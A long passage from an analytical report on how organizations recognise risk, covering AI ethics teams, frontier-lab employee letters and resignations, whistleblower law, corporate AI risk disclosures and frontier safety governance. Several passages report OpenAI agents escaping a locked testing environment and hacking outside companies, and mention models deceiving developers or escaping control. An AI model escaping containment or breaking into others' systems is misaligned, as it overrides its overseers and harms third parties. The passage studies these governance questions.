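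Internal documents can help show whether the targeting staff hid what they knew about fire. If they did, their secret papers should have contained estimates that they kept from others. Instead, the secret study of 1961 contains the same argument about unpredictability that they made elsewhere. There was some suppression, however. In 1957 Captain John Morse, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that the Pentagon had "rigorously suppressed" a study of weapons effects that planners overlooked, and had destroyed every copy. The study had concluded that planners could use smaller bombs if they counted all of a bomb's effects.

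Planners' reasons for leaving out fire also changed over time. In the 1950s they had no method for including it. By the early 1990s they had Brode's method. Colley still doubted it, but his remark about gravy sounds more like indifference than doubt. A better method could not have persuaded someone who thought the extra damage made no difference to the plan.

Eden compares the planners with the engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which twisted apart in the wind in 1940 because engineers did not yet calculate how moving air could make a bridge oscillate. Zimmerman objects that in such civilian cases, engineers learned from one or two failures and quickly changed their methods, while the targeting agencies did not change for five decades. But the engineers could see what they had left out once the bridge collapsed. The planners have had no such failure to learn from, because nobody has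 ever carried out the nuclear war plan.

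## Employees who press for recognition: AI ethics teams and frontier laboratories

Harold Brode worked for more than a decade to get fire damage included in the American nuclear war plan, and he wrote his results in the planners' own code to make them easier to accept. Management scholars call this kind of effort issue selling, which *Selling Issues to Top Management* (Dutton and Ashford, 1993) defines as behaviour meant to affect others' attention to an issue and their understanding of it. Which problems senior managers work on depends partly on what their staff bring to them.

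### What helps a seller

*Moves That Matter* (Dutton, Ashford and two colleagues, 2001) draws on 82 accounts of issue selling, or trying to get executives to pay attention to an issue, from managers at a hospital. The managers thought it helped to present the issue as a business plan with figures, link it to a goal executives already had, recruit colleagues and wait for a good moment. For example, a ward manager worried about exhausted nurses might do better by citing the cost of replacing those who quit than by appealing to fairness. The accounts are the managers' own explanations of what happened, so they are weak evidence of what persuades executives.

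Presenting an issue as a business matter also has a drawback. If replacement nurses become cheap, the ward manager's argument no longer holds, even though the nurses are as tired as before. Scott Sonenshein found in *Crafting Social Issues at Work* (2006) that people promoting social issues used more economic and less moral language than when explaining their private views. They may be giving up a good argument, because in experiments and surveys for *The Money or the Morals?* (2019), David Mayer and colleagues found that moral language worked well when it was tied to the organization's own values or mission.

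Employees who raise an issue also risk their reputations. *Out on a Limb* (Ashford and colleagues, 1998) found that women managers were less willing to raise the unequal treatment of women at work if they expected it to damage their image, and more willing if they had good relations with the decision-makers. An organization that punishes employees for bringing bad news will therefore hear less of it, and its executives may take the silence as reassurance.

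### Ethics staff without authority

In the late 2010s, several large technology companies hired people to find and reduce the harm their products might do, such as hiring software marking down women. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed such staff in Silicon Valley for *Owning Ethics* (2019) and called them "ethics owners". Three common beliefs limited what these staff could do: that clever engineers could work out for themselves what was right, that every problem should have a technical tool or checklist, and that ethics could go only as far as the market allowed. Lynn Eden would call this an organizational frame. Ethics owners who thought the company should not build a product at all could not turn that objection into a tool or checklist.

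*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Bogdana Rakova and colleagues, 2021) drew on interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organizations. The practitioners commonly described companies that acted on a harm only after reporters or regulators had raised it. It was often unclear who was accountable for such harms, and the companies rewarded other things.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila, draws on 25 interviews with technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. Product teams had launch dates to meet, and examining possible harms could delay a launch. Companies rewarded teams for improving metrics such as the number of people using a feature, but ethics staff had no comparable metric for harm avoided. Ethics staff could rarely order changes, so they had to persuade product teams one by one.

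Frequent reorganizations then broke up the relationships this persuasion depended on. If it takes three months to win a team's trust and the company reorganizes every year, an ethics worker can win over four teams before having to start again. Ali and colleagues concluded that individuals who raised problems bore the risk of doing so, especially if they came from marginalized groups. A product manager who resented a delay could complain about the colleague who had raised the problem, because no rule had required the review.

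Leading privacy officers faced some of the same resistance, but they could point to a regulator that might sue, which the ethics staff mostly could not do. All three studies are small, and their evidence comes mainly from the people doing the persuading. Product managers might have described some of the same requests as vague or too late to act on.

### What became of the teams

Many of these teams no longer exist. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, later led an ethics team at Twitter, which cut most of the team in November 2022 after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft's ethics and society team shrank from about 30 people in 2020 to seven by late 2022. The company eliminated it in March 2023 but kept a separate office that set policy on responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year. Much of the routine work has since passed to privacy offices.

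Teams concerned with more extreme dangers did not last either. The Next Web lists three at OpenAI. The company announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, but dissolved it in May 2024 after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That October, OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, named for artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, announced in July 2026 that he was leaving. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* reports that Chloé Bakalar, reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, then left after less than a year.

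A company can close a safety team but continue its work by moving the staff into research and product groups, where they may hear about a design while it is still easy to change. Engineers in Ari Waldman's study complained that reviews came only at the end. But a specialist who reports to the manager responsible for a launch may find it harder to oppose that launch.

### Voice and exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organization that is getting worse. Customers or employees can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change the organization, which he called voice. When people leave, the organization may not learn what went wrong. People who speak up can explain the problem, and managers are more likely to listen to someone who might otherwise leave. However, the people who care most about quality are often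 the first to leave, and the organization then loses its best critics.

Hirschman also saw that nobody can fully leave an organization whose failures harm everyone. An AI researcher who resigns is just as exposed to whatever the company builds. People in this position may stay too long because they believe things would be even worse without them. One of Hirschman's examples was the officials who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in Lyndon Johnson's government. Johnson reportedly greeted one aide with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing," and colleagues learned to expect and discount the doubters' objections.

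### A letter to the government

Employees of frontier developers spoke up in their largest numbers on 28 July 2026, when they published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers that day, all from companies building frontier models, and SmarterX, an AI training company, later put the number at more than 1,300. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

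A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The break-in looks like the kind of focusing event Thomas Birkland described, with specialists ready to propose a response. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development on 4 June.

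The letter was unusual for an employee protest because some of the employers supported it. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed it. In a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI accepted that the world may need to pace AI progress "at some point in the future", which a company could agree to without delaying anything.

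In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which asked more of employers than the 2026 letter did and drew far fewer signatures. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. By the standards of issue selling, the 2026 letter was much better packaged, because it brought in powerful allies, came at a good moment and did not accuse anyone in particular.

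Employees also had a good reason to address the government. Each company may want all of them to slow down but fear being the only one that does. Employees cannot solve that problem by persuading their own managers. They can achieve more when their own company can meet the demand alone. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in 2025.

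### Leaving in public

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and wrote in a post that "Neither company is acting responsibly". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he also urged other staff to rethink their work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have owned any of his promised shares. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

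Giving up the shares left Coxon with nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, which made the warning more credible but the forecast no more accurate. The resignation prompted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, to speak more openly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the risk of human extinction above 10 percent within a decade, while judging current models low-risk.

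Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Specialists who make this kind of move can keep using their knowledge, and METR can publish criticism that an employee might have to keep confidential, but evaluators depend on companies for access.

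On 3 October David Robinson explained in *The Atlantic* why he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that AI companies should copy nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and use layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him saying that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next".

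OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address some of the technical failures, but Robinson's main complaint was about pace and culture. OpenAI had also just cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed the company's own safety tests. The essay did not cause that decision, which came first.

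The resignations got far more public attention than an internal memo could, but their effect on the companies is harder to identify. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, but Anthropic had been moving towards that position since June.

### What the law protects

Employees who stay and object can also lose their jobs. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety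 ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The researchers feared colleagues would now be slower to object.

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report violations of the law, and many feared AI dangers involve no violation. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, goes further by protecting certain employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that developers may not use rules or contracts to silence these employees. Employees who win a lawsuit can recover their lawyers' fees.

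Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. According to another law firm, Greenberg Traurig (2025), the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and a quarterly summary to its officers and directors. This reporting channel could matter more than the right to sue, because an SB 53 report should reach the board even if every manager in between dislikes it, whereas an ethics worker in Ali's study had to persuade one product team after another.

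The protection is narrow, however. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon might well fall outside the definition. The law also sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A magazine essay, a social media post or a conversation with a private evaluator such as METR is not a report to any of the recipients the law names.

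*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) favours a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger without requiring a catastrophe or a violation of the law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals in August.

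The threat of losing money can keep employees quiet even where the law would protect them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after reporters wrote about the case.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published an open letter to researchers titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. On this view, a conscientious safety researcher may help a company go faster by making its products acceptable.

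Bengio also doubts that insiders can judge their own situation. He admits that he used to play down the dangers of AI so that he could continue with work he loved. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who, like Hirschman's officials, had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own part of it safe. Bengio is open about his interest in recruiting such people. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI, which offers them somewhere else to work. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

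The letter concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", chiefly that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. The cancelled Astra launch supports the case for staying, since somebody at OpenAI had to run the tests that the model failed. If the most worried researchers leave, less worried ones may design the next tests, and outside evaluators would have fewer insiders to tell them where to look. Bengio could reply that OpenAI's safeguards failed to contain its agents in July.

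Whether leaving helps depends partly on the person's job. Someone who mainly makes models more capable and is hard to replace should slow the company a little by leaving. The case for staying is strongest for a tester who can stop a launch and weakest for one whose findings never change a decision.

Employees also have more leverage when many of them act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within days. The threat worked because the board could still prevent the departures by giving in, whereas an employee who has already resigned no longer has that leverage. The OpenAI employees were also protecting the value of their own shares, while Coxon had to give his up.

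## AI risk in the reports and boards of ordinary companies

Most companies buy AI rather than build it, and few employ safety researchers who might press executives about its dangers. Even so, most large American companies added "AI risk" to their annual reports within about two years. The phrase covers risks as different as a chatbot insulting a customer and a new European law.

### How quickly mentions grew

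The Conference Board, a business research organization, tracks the annual reports of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. In 2023, 12 percent of these companies disclosed AI as a risk. Vien (2025) reports in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* that the share reached 58 percent in 2024, and notes that the count uses a broad definition of AI that includes robotics and automation. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72 percent disclosed AI as a risk in filings available by 15 August 2025.

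The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), released that April, gives 83 percent. This figure is also for 2025 but uses data from December, so part of the increase may come from companies that file in the autumn.

Smaller companies moved in the same direction. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports (10-Ks) from over 7,000 US companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4 percent for 2020 to over 43 percent for 2024. Of the 385 matches that the researchers checked by hand, only two had nothing to do with AI. But companies averaged only 2.7 different sentences on AI risk in 2024, and about a quarter of all companies listed AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their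 business.

Many British companies now mention AI as a risk in their annual reports, but few discuss it in detail. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to sort passages from 9,821 annual reports by 1,362 listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025. Only 4.3 percent of the 2025 reports both explained how the harm could happen and described a concrete response, such as a budget or a named safeguard.

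### What companies mean by AI risk

The most common AI worry among S&P 500 companies in 2025 was reputation, which 38 percent mentioned. Forty-five companies warned about AI projects that disappoint, and 42 about mistakes in front of customers. Cybersecurity came next, at 20 percent. Companies feared that criminals would use AI to attack them and that their own AI systems would give attackers new ways in. Forty-one companies cited changing regulation, and 24 cited intellectual property.

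Other studies rank these worries differently. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also read a sample of filings closely. Two researchers independently labelled each sentence as one or more of legal, competitive, reputational or societal, then settled their disagreements. Legal and competitive risks were the most common. Companies worried about the cost of complying with new rules and about falling behind rivals that adopted AI faster. In Britain, competition led with 27.4 percent of reports in 2025, followed by cybersecurity with 25.7 percent. Reputation and ethics together reached only 15.9 percent. The British breakdown is rough, because the model's category for a passage often differed from a human reader's.

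Companies also report bias as a risk, often as a threat to their image. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that about 30 percent of the companies in their random and large-technology samples mentioned discrimination or toxic content. Vien lists bias and fairness among the reputational risks. A hiring program that wrongly rejects applicants harms them first, but the company's filing may describe only the damage to the brand, which Hardy and Maguire would call risk translation.

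### The search for mass harm and loss of control

None of these studies reports how many ordinary companies warn of mass death or loss of human control over AI. The Conference Board's published breakdown has no such category. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues came closer, because they sorted the societal risks with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a list of 24 types of risk. These types include AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, AI with dangerous capabilities, and a type that combines cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

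They applied the list to 50 companies: the ten largest listed technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 chosen at random from those that had just begun to list AI as a risk but did not mention it in their business descriptions. They found nothing about dangerous capabilities, and their tally has no entry for AI pursuing its own goals. The combined type appeared at 23 of the 40 randomly chosen companies, but their example of misuse is ordinary hacking. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, warned that attackers were using AI to become more sophisticated.

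*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applied the same list to the filings of 328 companies that had been involved in at least one AI incident. One company disclosed the combined type at the end of 2022, and 45 percent did by the third quarter of 2026. The label does not separate weapons or mass death from hacking, so the rise does not by itself show growing concern about weapons or mass death. The paper draws no separate conclusion about mass harm or loss of control. One passage it reproduces under the label, from Meta's quarterly report of April 2026, concerns hackers who use AI.

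Jaworski and Sutton's ten categories include neither danger. The closest is national security, which 2.7 percent of British reports mentioned in 2025. Jaworski and Sutton checked the list for gaps by having a model invent its own labels for 100 passages, which it did for 96. None of the themes suggested a missing category. But even if 1 percent of all passages concerned loss of control, a random sample of 96 would have a 38 percent chance of containing none. Warnings about loss of control are evidently uncommon in ordinary companies' reports, but nobody has shown that there are none.

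### What boards know about AI

Few S&P 500 directors disclose expertise in AI, though the share rose from 1.5 percent in 2021 to 2.7 percent in 2025, according to the Conference Board. Over the same period, the share disclosing cybersecurity expertise rose from 15 to 27 percent, and the share disclosing technology expertise rose from 20 to 51 percent. Some of the technology experts surely understand AI, so 2.7 percent probably understates the share of directors who do.

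The share looks larger when researchers count companies with an AI expert on the board instead of individual directors. If every board had 11 members and none had more than one AI expert, experts could make up only 2.7 percent of directors and still sit on about 30 percent of boards. An earlier count by Nikitas, in *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar*, found at least one AI expert on the boards of 13 percent of S&P 500 companies.

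Estimates of board oversight vary even more. *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) reports that ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, reviewed the proxy statements that more than 3,000 US companies sent to shareholders before their annual meetings. Only 245 companies, about 8 percent, disclosed any board oversight of AI. *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (Hawkins, 2026) cites a McKinsey figure of 39 percent for the Fortune 100. McKinsey studied much larger companies and also counted a board as having oversight if it had one director with AI expertise.

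A committee's charter, the document that sets out its duties, can give AI a regular place on an agenda. The Society for Corporate Governance's *Meeting Investor Expectations on AI* (2026) reports that the accounting firm EY advised boards to consider whether charters and proxy statements could show more clearly which committee oversees AI and what managers report to it. EY drew on conversations with institutional investors that manage $55 trillion. But someone who read only the charters could wrongly conclude that nobody was responsible for AI when the full board oversees it. Nina Richardson, who sits on four boards, told Pellet in *The 2026 AI Board Playbook* that the full board usually discusses AI at every meeting because things move too fast to leave it to one committee.

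In autumn 2025, Corporate Board Member, a magazine for directors, and the Diligent Institute surveyed more than 200 public company directors. Pellet reports that the directors ranked AI as their second most pressing concern and as the most overlooked area of board oversight. The dangers people describe in Pellet's article are mostly dangers to the company itself, such as employees pasting company data into their personal chatbot accounts.

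The Conference Board also surveyed 130 executives who work in governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship (Morrison, 2026, *AI Governance*). Only 23 percent considered their board highly fluent in AI, and 25 percent thought it had little or no fluency. These executives probably know their boards well, but they may be poor judges of how much board members know about AI. Asked which AI risks mattered most to their company, 58 percent chose cybersecurity and data breaches. Privacy, operational problems and lawsuits followed.

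### Why filings are a poor guide to executives' priorities

Lawyers draft risk factors to protect the company. *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2025), a commentary from the law firm Jones Walker, calls the drafting "inherently defensive" and often influenced by what similar companies disclose. It cautions that the disclosures do not necessarily reveal which risks a company considers most significant.

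A lawyer updating last year's report for a furniture retailer can easily add a sentence warning that AI could damage the company's reputation. If the retailer's chatbot later insults customers and the share price falls, the company can point out that it warned investors. The lawyer might therefore add the sentence even if no executive has ever discussed AI. A competitor's lawyer who reads the report might then consider adding a similar warning.

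A precise account of how the chatbot could fail is riskier, because it might help a plaintiff argue that the company knew about the problem. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that fear of liability is one reason reports are vague. They also suggest that some companies want to show regulators and investors that they are aware of AI, and that others have not yet worked out how to manage it.

By the same logic, a lawyer has little reason to add a sentence about losing control of AI, because competitors do not include one and it would be unlikely to help in a lawsuit over a faulty chatbot. Readers can therefore infer as little about executives' private fears from its absence as from the presence of the sentence about reputation.

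The law limits defensive drafting, because a company can mislead investors if it describes a danger as hypothetical after the harm has happened. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle such a case over the misuse of users' data. But the SEC's AI-related court cases have mostly been against people who exaggerate what their AI can do. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) counts 23 AI-related cases the agency has brought in federal court since 2000, only three of which involved public companies.

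Allmendinger and colleagues provide the best evidence that a company's filings depend little on its own experience. They found 972 cases in which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk. Only 6 percent came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company, while 27 percent came in the first quarter of 2024, the first annual reporting season after a full year of ChatGPT.

That timing also complicates the idea that companies copy one another. Microsoft disclosed five types of AI risk in August 2018, including discrimination and loss of privacy, but before 2023 no more than 5 percent of the companies disclosed any one of them. Many companies then added these disclosures at about the same time, after ChatGPT appeared. If they had been imitating a pioneer, the disclosures should have spread gradually from 2018. Companies may still have copied one another's wording within a single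 reporting season.

Filings also change little after something goes wrong. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student, "Please die". Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already listed "harmful content" among the risks of AI in its previous annual report. Its next report kept that item and added an unrelated risk, the violation of publicity rights. Allmendinger and colleagues could compare filings from before and after 1,901 incidents, and they found that companies revised their warnings to refer to the incident in only about 1 percent of cases.

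### Whether graver risks can follow

Discussing familiar AI risks may have made it easier for boards to take up less familiar ones. Operational risk in banking started as a label for whatever was left over, and later acquired managers and a capital charge. AI risk has already widened in a similar way. The number of British reports that mentioned AI-generated misinformation or deepfakes rose from one in 2020 to 162 in 2025, and the number that mentioned effects on the workforce rose from three to 132. A board that already discusses AI every quarter could ask about loss of control at its next meeting, without setting up a committee or persuading anyone that AI belongs on the agenda.

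A report on familiar risks such as phishing, privacy law and chatbot errors can also easily fill the time a board sets aside for AI, leaving none for other risks. The same report lets the company truthfully tell shareholders that its board oversees AI risk. The security chief, the lawyers and the privacy officer each take the part that resembles their existing work, and none of them has an obvious reason to ask about a danger outside all three jobs.

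The incident study gives some support to both views. Before 2024, companies failed to disclose the relevant type of risk in 85 percent of incidents in which AI demeaned or discriminated against groups of people. Since then, that share has fallen to 3 percent. But companies disclosed the relevant type of risk in only four of the 169 incidents involving disinformation, mass surveillance, damage to public information or concentration of power, and the disclosure rate for these incidents has barely improved since 2024.

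The difference probably lies in who can make the company pay. People who suffer discrimination can sue or take their business elsewhere, whereas damage to public debate rarely gives any one person a claim. A catastrophe could ruin the company along with everyone else, which ought to matter to investors, but they could not avoid the loss by buying a competitor's shares. The SEC's rules also discourage companies from listing risks that would apply to any business. Companies therefore seem to report new dangers mainly when those dangers threaten their own profits in particular.

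A supermarket chain's silence about catastrophic AI risk matters less than silence in the prospectus of a company like Anthropic, which builds frontier models. The supermarket cannot make those models safe, but it can ask its supplier for evidence of safety, as companies did during the Year 2000 problem. In 2025, 12.2 percent of British reports mentioned AI risks from vendors or the supply chain, and Microsoft was the vendor named most often. If reporting everyday AI risks does lead companies to consider catastrophic ones, those that mentioned vendor risks should be among the first ordinary companies to ask what happens when a supplier loses control of a model.

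## Catastrophic AI risk inside the companies that build frontier models

A supermarket that asks its AI supplier for evidence of safety will probably receive a frontier safety framework, in which the developer lists capabilities that could make a model catastrophic, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards it plans to use. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. All three companies also have people responsible for the risk and committees that receive reports on it, so they show far more of the five signs of recognition than companies that only mention AI in their annual reports. It is less clear whether anyone can hold them to their frameworks, or whether the frameworks affect what they build and release.

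### How big a catastrophe has to be

The companies and their regulators do not agree on what counts as a catastrophe. Anthropic states in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as any statute defines it.

| Document | Harm it covers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or a breakdown of global systems |
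| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | "Severe harm", with no number |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| EU AI Act ("systemic risk") | Significant effects on the EU market, including harm to health, safety, rights or society, that can spread at scale |

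Suppose a model gives a terrorist expert help in making nerve gas, and the attack kills 200 people. California law would count that as a catastrophe, but the attack would fall well short of the death toll in OpenAI's definition and would hardly destabilize global systems. The companies might still have acted beforehand, because their thresholds depend on what a model can do rather than on deaths that have already occurred. Anthropic's lowest threshold for weapons, for example, is met when a model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use them.

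SB 53 is also narrower because it counts mass harm only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

The companies' lists of dangers also differ. All three have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have one for cyberattacks, but none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers them, and the company handles them through other rules. The EU's code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, while OpenAI dropped its persuasion category in 2025.

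Banks had similar arguments about operational risk until the Basel Committee settled on one definition. No authority has set a common definition for frontier developers. Anthropic addresses statutory definitions in separate compliance documents, so its staff may have to assess the same danger twice, using different tests.

### Who can stop a release

Anthropic's risk owner is its Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over the post in October 2024. The officer must approve relevant decisions to develop or release a model. The company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the officer decide whether the report's assessment is good enough and what to do next, then promptly send the report and their decision to the board.

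The directors therefore usually learn of the decision after the executives have made it. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. The board also receives quarterly updates on reports from staff that the company has broken its policy. At least 200 employees can read the unredacted Risk Report, so the company has many potential critics who know what the public version leaves out.

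The unusual part of Anthropic's governance is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. The safety policy also requires regular briefings for the Trust, and approval from both the Trust and the board for any report that relies on marginal risk. In April, the Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

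The trustees can't ordinarily veto a launch. To stop one, they could replace directors, and the board could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but the model might be on sale long before that. The founders will hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

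OpenAI's board has more direct power over releases. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can then require more safeguards or halt the release. OpenAI confirmed this power in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, so both have an interest in whether the committee keeps it. When the Associated Press asked in November 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped a launch, Kolter declined to answer.

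At Google DeepMind, internal councils of executives and specialists review frontier risks. Co-founder Shane Legg leads one of them, the AGI Safety Council. The company belongs to Alphabet, whose directors also oversee an advertising business, a video site and a fleet of driverless cars. Outsiders can learn less about what information reaches Alphabet's directors than about what reaches the directors of Anthropic or OpenAI.

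### What governments can enforce

A company can rewrite a voluntary framework whenever it likes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes this a little harder. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

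The duty to follow the framework lets a state enforce a company's own promises, but only those in the document the company files for this purpose. It also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A developer that promises "appropriate" testing has more room to argue that it complied than one that promises to test every model for 30 days. Fortune reported such an argument in February 2026, when a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation and called the framework's wording ambiguous.

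The definition of a critical safety incident also leaves a gap. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, the developer must report it only if it fits another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's testing environment in July and broke into other companies' systems injured nobody, so a similar escape might not qualify.

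New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state. The audits' value will depend largely on what the auditors examine. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review of its own policy, but that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An accounting firm once approved Facebook's privacy programme while Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook users' data was still secret.

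European law has more force. Under the code of practice, which all three companies have signed, a developer must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a death within ten days. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

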